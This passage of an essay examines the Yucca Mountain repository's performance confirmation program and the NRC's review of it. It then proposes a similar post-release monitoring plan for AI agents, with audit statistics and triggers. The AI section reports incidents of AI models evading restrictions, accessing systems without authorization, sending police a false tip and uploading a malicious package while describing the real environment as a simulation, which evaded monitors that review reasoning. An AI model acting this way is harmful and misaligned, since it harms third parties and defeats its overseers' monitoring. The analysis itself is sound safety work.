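The two sides never agreed on an explanation. In 2003, the Las Vegas Sun's *UNLV scientists asked to study Yucca radioactivity* reported that Paces, of the Geological Survey, attributed the chlorine-36 to cosmic rays, while Roback, of Los Alamos, disagreed. Their 2006 joint report gives separate interpretations on several points and recommends further checks for contamination and another independent study with new samples. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, re-examined the conflict with new data of its own in *Bomb-Pulse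 Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*. Later measurements suggested a bomb pulse in rock from one fault at repository depth but not at four other sites in the tunnel.

In the ten years between the draft report and the joint one, the Secretary of Energy judged the site suitable and Congress endorsed it. The finding predated Subpart F, so DOE had no condition limit for it and did not have to send the kind of evaluation report described above. A fixed trigger might have stopped the project over contaminated samples, but without one, the Secretary and Congress made the most important decision about the site while the laboratories still disagreed about how to rinse the rock.

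DOE's modelers also went ahead without an agreed answer. They had already built a flow model in which faults cut through the softer layer and carry a little water down quickly. Without those faults, the modeled water took far longer than 50 years to get through. *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain* (2003) tested flow models of this kind against the measurements and found a very strong association between high ratios and faults that cut the layer. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in the 2008 application, plots the ratios along the tunnel and compares how much water moves through pores, fractures and faults. DOE had also said in 2003 that its design would compensate for fast-moving water.

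This was a reasonable way to treat the result in a dose calculation, since a small amount of fast water may add little to the dose while the packages are intact, but it was less satisfactory as preparation for monitoring. DOE planned to keep testing the age and chemistry of underground water during construction and would have needed a baseline. A new ratio of 2,000 near a fault would be within the range expected from the Los Alamos results, but if DOE used the Geological Survey's results as the baseline, it would be more than three times the highest value in the 34 borehole samples and could start the chain of notices.

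## How the NRC judged the plan, and the halt of 2010

When NRC staff issued their findings on the performance confirmation program in December 2014, DOE had written test plans for only three of the 20 activities and had stopped collecting data almost five years earlier. The staff still found that the program met every requirement of Subpart F, because they were judging DOE's description of it. Part 63 requires an application for construction authorization to describe a program that meets Subpart F, and the staff held that DOE did not need a finished plan at that stage.

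### The four acceptance criteria

NRC staff set out their standard in section 2.4 of the Yucca Mountain Review Plan (NUREG-1804). It is guidance for reviewers and does not bind DOE. It contains review methods, acceptance criteria and model wording for the findings, with one criterion for each section of Subpart F.

| Criterion | Section | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| General requirements | 63.131 | Which barriers DOE will test and how it chose them; the changes it expects; a check of each test for possible harm to the repository; terms for updating the plan |
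| Geotechnical and design parameters | 63.132 | A list based on importance to safety; baselines that use all data available when DOE applied; acceptable variations; reliable or replaceable instruments |
| Design testing | 63.133 | Tests in conditions like those the component will face; trials of any backfill and of seals before full-scale use |
| Waste packages | 63.134 | Representative packages and surroundings; checks for weld defects and handling damage; sensors that can survive underground or be replaced |

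The criteria are more specific than the rule, covering details that Subpart F does not mention, such as damage to a package during handling and whether a sensor can withstand heat and radiation. Under the second criterion, DOE needs a good reason to leave out a parameter that is important to waste isolation. DOE might show that the baseline is already well established, or that construction and waste are unlikely to change the parameter.

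The criteria set no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum sample of waste packages or the smallest change that the program must be able to detect, so the reviewer has to decide without them whether a list is "reasonable and complete." The Department of Energy opened its chapter on performance confirmation with a table that matches each part of the text to the criteria it addresses, which made it easy to check the text against the criteria.

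Reviewers use performance assessment results to confirm that DOE's lists of geotechnical parameters and engineered components are complete. This check can miss the same items as DOE's own model-based ranking. The NRC's waste advisory committee had heard that objection, and a request for outside reviewers, at the 2003 workshop recorded in *Proceedings of the ACNW Working Group on the Performance Confirmation Plans* (2004).

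The criteria do not require outside reviewers. The main outside check was the NRC staff's technical review, which filled a separate volume on safety after closure. That check had some value, since the staff had disagreed with DOE in 2003 about the importance of the saturated zone. But the staff were reviewing the model DOE had submitted, and they had no monitoring program of their own that might reveal something missing from it.

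The model findings in the review plan also set a higher standard than the staff later applied. Their suggested wording is that an acceptable program "will be conducted". In 2014 the staff found that DOE had "described" a program that would provide the required data. This wording gives a weaker assurance but is easier to defend, because no reviewer could know what DOE would do over the next century.

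### Two sets of questions

The staff sent DOE two sets of requests for additional information about the program. DOE answered the first on October 28, 2009, and the second on February 23, 2010. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the answers settled several points that the application had left open:

- DOE would give the NRC each future test plan when it issued the plan, before starting the test.
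- Before building or running a test, DOE would document whether it could impair waste isolation or interfere with another test.
- DOE would narrow precipitation monitoring and waste form testing, as described earlier.

DOE also supplied a schedule, under which it would finish the plans for mapping and seepage before underground construction. It would finish the plans for the saturated zone, alluvium, corrosion, waste forms and seals during construction, and those for dust, waste packages and the movement of rock in the heated drift only once the repository was operating.

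This schedule weakens one of the staff's main arguments, that test plans can wait because DOE was only asking for permission to build. DOE would next apply for a license to receive waste, and the NRC would have to decide on that application before operations began. Under the schedule, it could do so without a finished plan for monitoring waste packages. The Commission could therefore give up its strongest power, to keep waste out, before it knew how many packages DOE would inspect or what DOE would count as a bad result.

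### What the staff accepted

The staff accepted all 20 activities, and their evaluations follow the same pattern. They first found that the proposed measurements related to the barrier in question. They then accepted DOE's account of where it would get the baseline, usually the performance assessment and its supporting reports. Finally, they cited their own understanding of the subject, gained from years of dealing with DOE before it applied and from reviewing the rest of the application.

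For the monitoring devices that did not yet exist, the staff relied on the Commission's 2001 explanation of the rule, in which the Commission had declined to restrict DOE's choice of test methods. They also relied on DOE's promise to finish each test plan before the test began.

The volume contains only one proposed license condition, and it does not concern performance confirmation. If DOE identified a safety question that needed research, the condition would require it to report on the research within six months and every six months after that. Neither DOE nor the staff had identified any such question. The staff did not propose a deadline for the 17 missing test plans.

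In the same volume, the staff found that DOE had failed on two other subjects because it did not own the land for the repository and had not obtained the water rights it might need. A promise to acquire them was not enough. When the staff completed their review in January 2015, they recommended against authorizing construction for the time being, partly for these reasons. They treated the performance confirmation program differently because Part 63 requires DOE to hold the land but, at this stage, only to describe that program.

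### How well the reasons hold up

The staff were right that the rule did not require a finished plan. Some of the methods depended on a repository that had not been built, and a camera specification written in 2008 would be useless by the time DOE needed the camera. But the staff's own criteria called for more than a general description, and on several points the staff accepted less than those criteria suggest.

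| In the review plan | What the staff accepted |
|---|---|
| The baseline for each parameter is reasonable | For many parameters, an account of where DOE would get the baseline |
| DOE has provided acceptable variations from its design assumptions | A procedure for reporting results beyond limits that DOE would mostly set later |
| Sensors can survive conditions underground, or DOE can replace them | DOE's intention to develop remote devices, or to find another method if pressure sensors proved impractical |
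| Monitoring covers closure welds, fabrication defects and handling damage | Remote visual checks of representative packages, and laboratory tests of welded metal samples |

The staff's evaluation of waste package monitoring omits handling damage, although corrosion could start at a dent or scratch from a crane. A metal sample that never went through the handling equipment would not reveal this damage.

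The Commission wanted to leave DOE free to choose its methods, which is a good reason to wait for better instruments but a weaker one to postpone the limits. DOE could have stated in 2008 how much seepage would cast doubt on its safety case without deciding whether to measure the water with a camera or a collection tray. It might have had to adjust the figure later to allow for the instrument's error, but the NRC could then have compared the new figure with the original.

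Accepting many promises at once also adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 17 future test plans had a 95 percent chance of being adequate and that the chances were independent. The chance that all 17 would be adequate is

0.95¹⁷ = 42 percent.

DOE's promise to send the plans was important because the NRC could catch a poor plan when it arrived. But DOE promised only to send each plan before the test started, not to wait for the staff's comments, and the staff did not propose a waiting period. A condition requiring DOE to submit each plan 60 days before the test, and to get approval for its condition limits, would have made the later review more reliable without setting the methods in 2014.

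The evaluations also contain mistakes. In four of the 20, the concluding sentence names a different activity from the one under review. For example, the staff approve seismicity monitoring by finding that "drift inspection" meets the rule. For unsaturated zone testing, the staff's reasons are wrong as well. DOE designed these tests to check how well rock below the repository holds radionuclides, but the reasons concern water flow and the barrier above the repository. The staff also cite their understanding of earthquakes as a basis for accepting the seal tests.

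These are probably copying errors, since the descriptions of the activities are correct. They suggest that the staff wrote the findings from a template, but they do not show that any of the 20 activities was inadequate. A reader cannot tell from the published text why the staff accepted unsaturated zone testing.

### What DOE would have been bound to do

The staff answered many doubts about the future by pointing out that DOE would have to carry out the approved program if the NRC authorized construction. Hansen (2011), in *Repository Performance Confirmation*, calls such a program a binding commitment to the regulator. But he writes that the wording of DOE's plan did not commit DOE to particular parameters or methods, which would remain preliminary until DOE put them in a test plan.

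Hansen worked at Sandia and had helped to describe the program in 2007, so he was well placed to know what DOE intended. If he was right, DOE would have had to run a program but could largely have decided what 17 of its activities contained. Sandia already expected the next revision to reduce the number of activities. Hansen considered the original selection "subjective in many respects" and favored choosing activities by a statistical ranking of their effect on the projected dose. In 2014 the NRC staff nevertheless found that the 20 activities adequately covered the assumptions that mattered most to risk.

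At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, DOE settled the details of its monitoring before the repository opened in 1999. DOE chose ten parameters for its application to the Environmental Protection Agency, including the rate at which the salt closes in on the tunnels, the composition of the groundwater and the rate of drilling nearby. It reports on them every year, and a result outside the range set by the "trigger values" leads to further evaluation. Hansen judged the monitoring effective both technically and in reassuring the public.

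The list also proved hard to change. According to Hansen, one of the ten parameters has no relation to the repository's performance, and another, the sinking of the ground surface, has little effect on it. In 2001 a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended using the decades before closure to monitor selected indicators of performance. Ten years later DOE was still monitoring the original ten parameters. This experience supports the NRC staff's preference for flexibility about what to measure, but it does not justify leaving out trigger values. DOE set them in New Mexico and still allowed for judgment when a result exceeded one.

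### Nevada and the drip shields

In December 2008, Nevada filed 229 contentions, the formal term for objections that a party wants the licensing judges to hear. It objected that the drip shields would not be installed until shortly before closure. The NRC would have to license the repository based on a promise that a later generation would buy thousands of titanium shields and place them by remote control.

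In May 2009 the judges admitted most of Nevada's contentions. To have a contention admitted, a party must state a specific issue, give some support for it and show a genuine dispute with the application. It does not have to prove its case, so the ruling did not mean the judges agreed with Nevada. The judges suspended the hearing in 2011 without deciding whether the repository was safe enough to build.

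The best answer to Nevada is that the Commission could refuse the closure amendment until the drip shields were in place. But if fallen rock blocked a drift, or Congress declined to pay for the titanium, the Commission could only keep the repository open or order DOE to remove the waste.

Performance confirmation could have reduced this risk by testing the installation early. In its application, DOE wrote that design tests related to seals, backfill and drip shields would begin early in construction. But the staff reported that, apart from the work on waste packages, the design-testing group included only seal and backfill testing. For the shields, the staff relied on other activities, mainly corrosion tests of titanium samples and measurements in the heated drift. None of these would test the installation, and the staff did not ask DOE for a trial in their chapter on performance confirmation.

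### The halt

On February 26, 2010, three days after DOE answered the second set of questions, William Boyle of DOE's waste office wrote to the NRC that the department would stop performance confirmation activities at the site, including data collection. DOE asked to withdraw the application the following week. The dates below come from the NRC's 2014 review and its *Technical Evaluation Report*, which the staff prepared in 2011 while closing down their work.

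| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2010 | DOE announces the end of performance confirmation activities |
| March 3, 2010 | DOE asks the licensing judges for permission to withdraw its application |
| May 21, 2010 | DOE tells the NRC that it is suspending all work on the application |
| June 2010 | The judges refuse the withdrawal |
| July 29, 2010 | A DOE memorandum covers the transfer of the waste office's records to the Office of Legacy Management |
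| September 30, 2010 | DOE's waste office ceases operations |
| October 1, 2010 | NRC staff begin an orderly closure of their review |
| September 2011 | The Commission splits evenly on whether to uphold the judges, who suspend the hearing |
| August 2013 | A federal appeals court orders the NRC to resume the licensing process |
| December 2014 | NRC staff publish their findings on performance confirmation |

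The measurements ended because DOE was abandoning the project. DOE did not cite any result from the program as a reason for stopping. Condition limits and reporting deadlines could not have prevented the halt, because they work only while measurements continue.

Judging by the staff's two reviews, the halt had little effect on their judgment. In the 2011 report they deliberately drew no conclusions about whether DOE complied with the rule, but they called DOE's description reasonable and consistent with the review plan. Three years later, they found that essentially the same description met the rule. The main change was in their task. After the court's order, the Commission told them to complete the safety evaluation, which required formal findings.

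### Did the program still meet the rule?

Subpart F requires the performance confirmation program to start during site characterization and continue until permanent closure. By December 2014, DOE had collected no data for the program since early 2010, and the office responsible had closed. The NRC staff still found that the requirement was met, because the halt did not alter the assumptions, data and analyses that DOE had already submitted, and because DOE would have to carry out the program if the Commission authorized construction.

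This reading of the rule is sensible. The staff were reviewing an application, and at that stage they had to decide whether DOE had described a program that would continue. Under a stricter reading, in which any interruption broke the requirement, a single lost season of data could disqualify the site forever. The NRC had also not yet granted DOE an authorization that it could enforce.

The staff's first reason is less convincing as a statement about evidence. The data submitted in 2008 were unchanged, but performance confirmation exists to compare such data with later measurements, and the staff did not discuss what DOE had lost by not collecting those measurements. During a long pause before construction, DOE also loses time it could have used to improve its baselines for conditions that digging will change.

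The program had also shrunk well before 2010. Hansen lists 11 activities that had begun in some form during site characterization; the other nine had not started. The first two columns of the table below follow his account, and the third gives the likely consequence of the gap.

| Activity | Status before the halt | What a gap could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation monitoring | Active at six stations | The rainfall record at those stations |
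| Seismicity monitoring | Active | Earthquakes too small for more distant instruments to detect |
| Construction effects monitoring | Active, but dependent on access to the tunnel | The timing of wall movements; surviving pins could still show the total |
| Corrosion testing | In the laboratory, under a separate science program | Years of exposure for any samples removed from a test |
| Saturated zone monitoring | To be discontinued | Past water levels and chemistry |
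| Alluvium testing | Run independently by Nye County | Little, because DOE could repeat the tests |
| Waste form testing | Not under way | Time, but few results that DOE could not obtain later |
| Seepage monitoring | Suspended until construction | Any drips that appeared and dried up unseen |
| Mapping, water and rock testing, unsaturated zone testing | Suspended until construction | Little, if the rock stayed undisturbed |

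The entry for the saturated zone conflicts with DOE's application, which said this monitoring would continue until closure. According to Hansen, the office of the project's chief scientist and Sandia agreed that the work was valuable but not critical at the time. The NRC staff repeated DOE's commitment in 2014 without mentioning that the project had planned to stop the monitoring. The rule requires the program as a whole to continue, so the three measurements still active at the start of 2010 may have been enough to satisfy it, but none were active after February.

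### The gap in the records

A gap in monitoring weakens later conclusions. In the earlier rainfall example, yearly totals have a standard deviation of 80 millimeters. A record from 1994 through 2009 covers 16 years, so its average has a standard error of 80/√16, or 20 millimeters. If DOE had kept measuring through 2025, the record would cover 32 years and the standard error would be about 14 millimeters. The smallest difference from the model detectable at two standard errors would have fallen from 40 millimeters to about 28.

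Other weather stations in the region could help DOE estimate the missing totals, but the estimates would add their own error. Desert storms can be very local, so DOE would need to know how closely rainfall at the other stations had matched rainfall at the mountain.

New instruments create a further problem. An operator replacing a working gauge can run the old and new ones side by side to measure the difference between them, but after a long gap the old gauge may no longer work. If the new gauges caught 5 percent more rain and snow, a station that averages 200 millimeters a year would show a false increase of 10 millimeters, half the 20-millimeter shift that DOE would already need more than a century to detect reliably.

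DOE also has to be able to use its existing records. Rock measurements are of limited value if nobody can find the calibration data or the samples they refer to. In a 2013 report to Congress, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board examined DOE's efforts to preserve the project's records. Preserving documents protects the baseline that existed in 2010, but it does not add to that baseline or retain the people who know which measurements to trust.

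### What a restart would need

Hansen thought DOE could "readily" restart the program if licensing resumed, because DOE and its laboratories had gained experience in planning it. In the same report, he notes that the tunnel measurements depend on underground access and that even earthquake and rainfall monitoring need money and technical support. DOE had also planned to update all three existing test plans in fiscal year 2010. His optimism is therefore more convincing for the program's design than for the measurements, and he was writing only a year and a half after the halt.

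Official estimates of a restart have concentrated on licensing. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that DOE and the NRC would both have to rebuild their capacity, including staff with the right expertise. The NRC estimated that it would need about $330 million to finish reviewing the application and hold the hearing. That figure excludes DOE's costs for reopening the tunnel, replacing instruments and resuming measurements.

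Hansen did not know whether DOE would resume the measurements along with the licensing process or wait until the NRC authorized construction. By the staff's reasoning, DOE would not have to carry out the program until then. If licensing resumed in 2027 and took five years, DOE could wait until 2032 to restart its rain gauges, 22 years after it stopped using them. It would be better to restart the precipitation, earthquake and groundwater measurements as soon as licensing resumed. They do not require new tunnels or waste, and each year of data from before construction would add to a baseline that DOE could not extend later.

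## Writing such a program for a deployed AI system

A company that releases an AI model also relies on a safety case that it can only partly test in advance. Its staff test the model for weeks or months, judge it safe enough, and then let customers use it for tasks that no tester tried. The company could follow the steps of performance confirmation after release. The test plan below is inferred from the repository rule, uses invented numbers, and is not an existing AI standard. The incidents, measurements and laws discussed after it are real.

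The plan concerns an AI agent, a model that works on its own by running programs, browsing websites and filling in forms. A task is one job, from the user's request to the agent's final answer. A transcript records what the agent wrote and did during a task.

### From a release decision to a test plan

The developer starts by writing down the assumptions that justified the release, in a form that a measurement could contradict. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that its models of that summer did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This is a clear conclusion, but "significant" is as hard to test here as it is in Subpart F. DOE made its dose forecast testable by dividing it into barriers. An AI developer could divide its conclusion into narrower claims:

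- The agent attempts an unauthorized harmful action in at most 1 of 100,000 tasks.
- A monitor that can block actions in real time stops at least 90 percent of those attempts.
- The agent behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests.
- The agent lacks the skills to cause a disaster if the other safeguards fail.

A strong barrier can hide the weakness of another, as intact waste packages hide the condition of the rock below them. If the monitor blocks nearly every harmful action, customers will report few problems even if the model's behavior is getting worse. The developer should therefore count attempts at harm, including blocked ones, as well as completed harm.

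Next, the developer chooses what to measure. "Misalignment", a model's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend, is too abstract to count. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic recommends looking for concrete, measurable acts, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabeling a transcript. A list of acts can still leave out the one that matters. DOE's safeguard against such omissions was to map every new tunnel, whether or not its model included a fault there. Similarly, an AI developer can have people read some randomly chosen transcripts from start to finish without a checklist.

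The baseline has to use the same unit as the assumption. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, or single responses. That ceiling is 10 in 100,000, so the rate could be nearly ten times the one assumed above. An agent may also need many completions for one task. If a task took 50 and each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of a violation, about one task in 200 would contain a violation.

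Finally, the developer decides who hears about a bad result and what happens next. A plan for the first assumption might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Monthly audit of 1,000,000 randomly chosen tasks, including the company's internal ones |
| First limit | 16 harmful actions in a month |
| Notice | The head of safety within a day, an outside evaluator within five days |
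| Action | Explain every case in writing within 30 days |
| Second limit | 21 harmful actions in a month, or a single action that does severe damage |
| Notice | The regulator and anyone harmed, within two days |
| Action | Switch off the ability involved, such as submitting forms |
| Restart | After the developer has explained the cases and the outside evaluator has replied |

The second action is the automatic response that Subpart F lacks. It would also be less disruptive than stopping work in a repository, because a developer can switch off one ability within hours and leave the rest of the product running.

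### An audit of one million tasks

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an audit of 1,000,000 tasks should find 10 harmful actions on average. The number in any one month will vary by chance. If the actions are independent and rare, the probability of finding exactly *k* of them is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!,

where m is the expected number, here 10. The probabilities for 0 to 15 add up to 95.1 percent. A limit of 16 or more therefore gives a false alarm in about 5 percent of months, or once every 20 months.

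This assumes that the audit catches every case. The next table shows what happens if it catches only half.

| True rate per 100,000 tasks | Chance of reaching 16 if the audit catches all | Chance if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 84% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 43% |
| 4 | More than 99.9% | 84% |

With a true rate of 2, the audit finds about 10 cases, which is what the developer expected at a rate of 1, so the monthly count would not reveal the error. A developer who knew the catch rate could lower the limit to 10, which would give a false alarm in about 3 percent of months. But the audit would then detect the doubled rate in only 54 percent of months, instead of 84. To restore the original performance, the developer would have to audit 2,000,000 tasks.

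The catch rate is therefore as important as the count, and the developer has to measure it separately. One way is to plant known violations among the transcripts. If auditors catch 50 of 100 planted cases, the catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent, and 10 real findings stand for about 17 to 25 real cases. Another is to run two independent audits. If one finds 10 cases, the other finds 8, and 4 appear in both lists, the estimated total is

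10 × 8 / 4 = 20.

Both methods can underestimate how many cases are missed. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and two audits that share a blind spot will agree even though both miss the same cases.

Harmful actions may also come in groups, because one faulty tool or badly worded instruction can affect many tasks. If they always come in fours, ten expected actions are 2.5 expected groups, and four groups are enough to reach 16, so the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 percent to 24 percent. Counting separate causes as well as actions would help reviewers tell one repeated fault from a general decline.

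The second limit, 21, produces a false alarm about once in 50 years of monthly audits. A doubled rate would reach it in 44 percent of months and a tripled rate in 96 percent. The two limits serve the same purposes as the two thresholds in DOE's seismicity plan.

Whether a rate of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable depends on how many people use the agent and how bad the actions are. At 10 million tasks a day, that rate allows 100 harmful actions. A rude e-mail also counts the same as a break-in, so the plan lets a single severe action trigger the second limit.

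### How long a harmful action can go unnoticed

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was supposed to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page about the killing, it filled in the tip form as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" nearby. The police system marked the message as spam, and nobody investigated it.

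Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test records on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The company had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left tests it considered lower-risk until last. Reviewers who rank by expected risk look last where they expect no trouble, which was also a weakness in DOE's choice of measurements.

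The case also shows why an audit needs its own definition of harm. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These instructions didn't clearly rule out submitting a form, so an audit that counted only broken instructions might have recorded nothing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with three other kinds of behavior: running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and using URL shorteners to evade a limit on a browsing tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal. Novaknown objects that a police spam filter, and nothing on Anthropic's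 side, kept the tip from doing harm. The objection is fair, because a developer can't count someone else's spam filter as a barrier of its own unless it has tested it.

Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip. It then moved some evaluations offline, abandoned others and built a tool to detect and block such actions. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes the company as reporting that the tool blocked all the cases described in the company's post. The tool needed to pass this test, but passing is weak evidence because the developers already knew those cases when they built it. Cases found later would be better evidence of its catch rate.

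More serious incidents had come to light that summer. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and left them connected to the internet by mistake, while the instructions stated that there was no connection. In a September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic described how its searches for them went:

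| Search | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, published July 30 | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises | Three incidents |
| Second, in August | Transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Third, afterward | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four, and nothing similar or worse |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The measured rate also depends heavily on which tasks are counted. The first three incidents comprised six runs, or about 4 per 100,000 transcripts in the first search. Over the whole third search, the rate for the seven known runs was about 1 in 69 million. The first figure comes from exercises in which the model's job was to attack something, and the second includes many transcripts where it had no opportunity for such behavior. Neither is the rate in ordinary use,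 where Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely, which is the kind of assumption a program after release should test.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the environment in its written reasoning as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

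Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Live monitors that block actions reliably caught them, but monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning described the harm as simulated. In the audit above, the catch rate was the same for every harmful action. If an audit catches most minor cases but misses the gravest, dividing the count by an average catch rate will give a reassuring estimate that mostly reflects the minor cases. Planted cases should therefore include severe ones with plausible excuses.

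Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation. In September it attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A test plan that allows only one evaluation of each incident could have left the July explanation uncorrected. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to employees for its own investigation. This is closer to what Nye County wanted at Yucca Mountain than anything DOE arranged.

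Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the immediate response. The company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Most of this work resumed once a monitor was in place, but some environments stayed off until someone could check them by hand. These were sensible, local pauses with conditions for restarting, much like the second action in the plan, but Anthropic devised them after the incidents. If it had written down a limit beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it stopped when it should have.

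The same post reports that monitors had flagged faulty training environments before the incidents, but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives and left the environments in use. This confirms an earlier worry about false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### A trend that changed in 2026

In the second case, a measurement departed from its expected course. Before reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is another way of expressing loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record and argued that developers should use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

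*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

A change of this kind affects how long a safety case stays current. Suppose a developer repeats its full safety review whenever loss has fallen by 0.022. It would do this once a year at the old rate, but at the new rate it would have to do it about every seven weeks or let each review cover a much larger jump in ability.

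Several people proposed explanations that would make the break less alarming. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, part of the steep slope is catching up and need not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. He doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He also raises the possibility that the data don't correct for a change in how the models split text into units. This would resemble the effect of the new seismic network at Yucca Mountain, which made small earthquakes seem more common. However, the change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot easily explain a break two years later.

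Other measures did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why two indexes of overall ability stayed on trend. Measures had also disagreed when Epoch AI, a research group, looked for an earlier acceleration associated with reasoning models. It found one on other measures but not on an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best.

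As with chlorine-36, experts are deciding what a surprising result means after seeing it. Two lines with a movable break will always fit past data at least as well as one line, so analysts must check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A limit set beforehand avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose that in January 2026 OpenAI had committed to an outside review if loss fell 0.05 further than the old trend predicted. At the new rate the gap grows by 0.134 a year, so it would have reached the limit after about four and a half months, around the end of June. METR's analysis appeared on November 24. The limit would have set when the discussion had to start, though it would not have explained the break.

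Pachocki's proposal goes further than a review. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which developers could each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve in reply but warned of drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which supplies much of what makes a model useful and potentially dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

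A firm limit on loss could also lead developers to seek more improvement from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica reports from an Anthropic post. DOE would have had a similar incentive to work around a limit if crossing it had closed the repository. The best answer is to set limits on several measures, including the released model's behavior, so that an improvement is still measured if developers move it from one stage of training to another.

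### Which rules fix limits and responses in advance

For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 72 comes closest to Subpart F. The provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan, and use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Like Subpart F, the article leaves the numbers to the plan. If the provider concludes that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A general-purpose agent does not fall under Article 72 merely because it is powerful.

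The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, fits the example better. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A developer that signs must define in advance which levels of risk it will accept, monitor its models after release, and act if a risk becomes unacceptable, restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. It must send a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code's requirements for responding to problems are stronger than Subpart F's, though the developer still writes its own limits, as DOE did.

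California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition covers cases such as a loss of control that injures someone, but probably not a false police tip that went to a spam folder.

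Federal policy changed quickly in the fall of 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that after Anthropic disclosed the incidents on government websites, the White House's AI task force told companies to notify the government of security incidents and fix them, and called the process "not optional". A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the task force's warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

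Developers' own frameworks set some limits in advance, mostly on what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches a "High" level of capability in areas such as biology needs stronger safeguards before release. But a capability threshold doesn't limit how often a released model may misbehave. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes risk reports every three to six months, which let reviewers regularly compare the safety case with new evidence.

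Proposals for dynamic safety cases would fill this gap. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted a method from self-driving cars. The developer breaks its safety argument into linked claims and attaches measurable indicators to them. When an indicator passes its threshold, the developer has to review the claims that depend on it. This closely resembles performance confirmation but has a clear advantage, because the links show in advance which conclusions a bad result would undermine. However, the developer would still have to decide what to switch off during the review.

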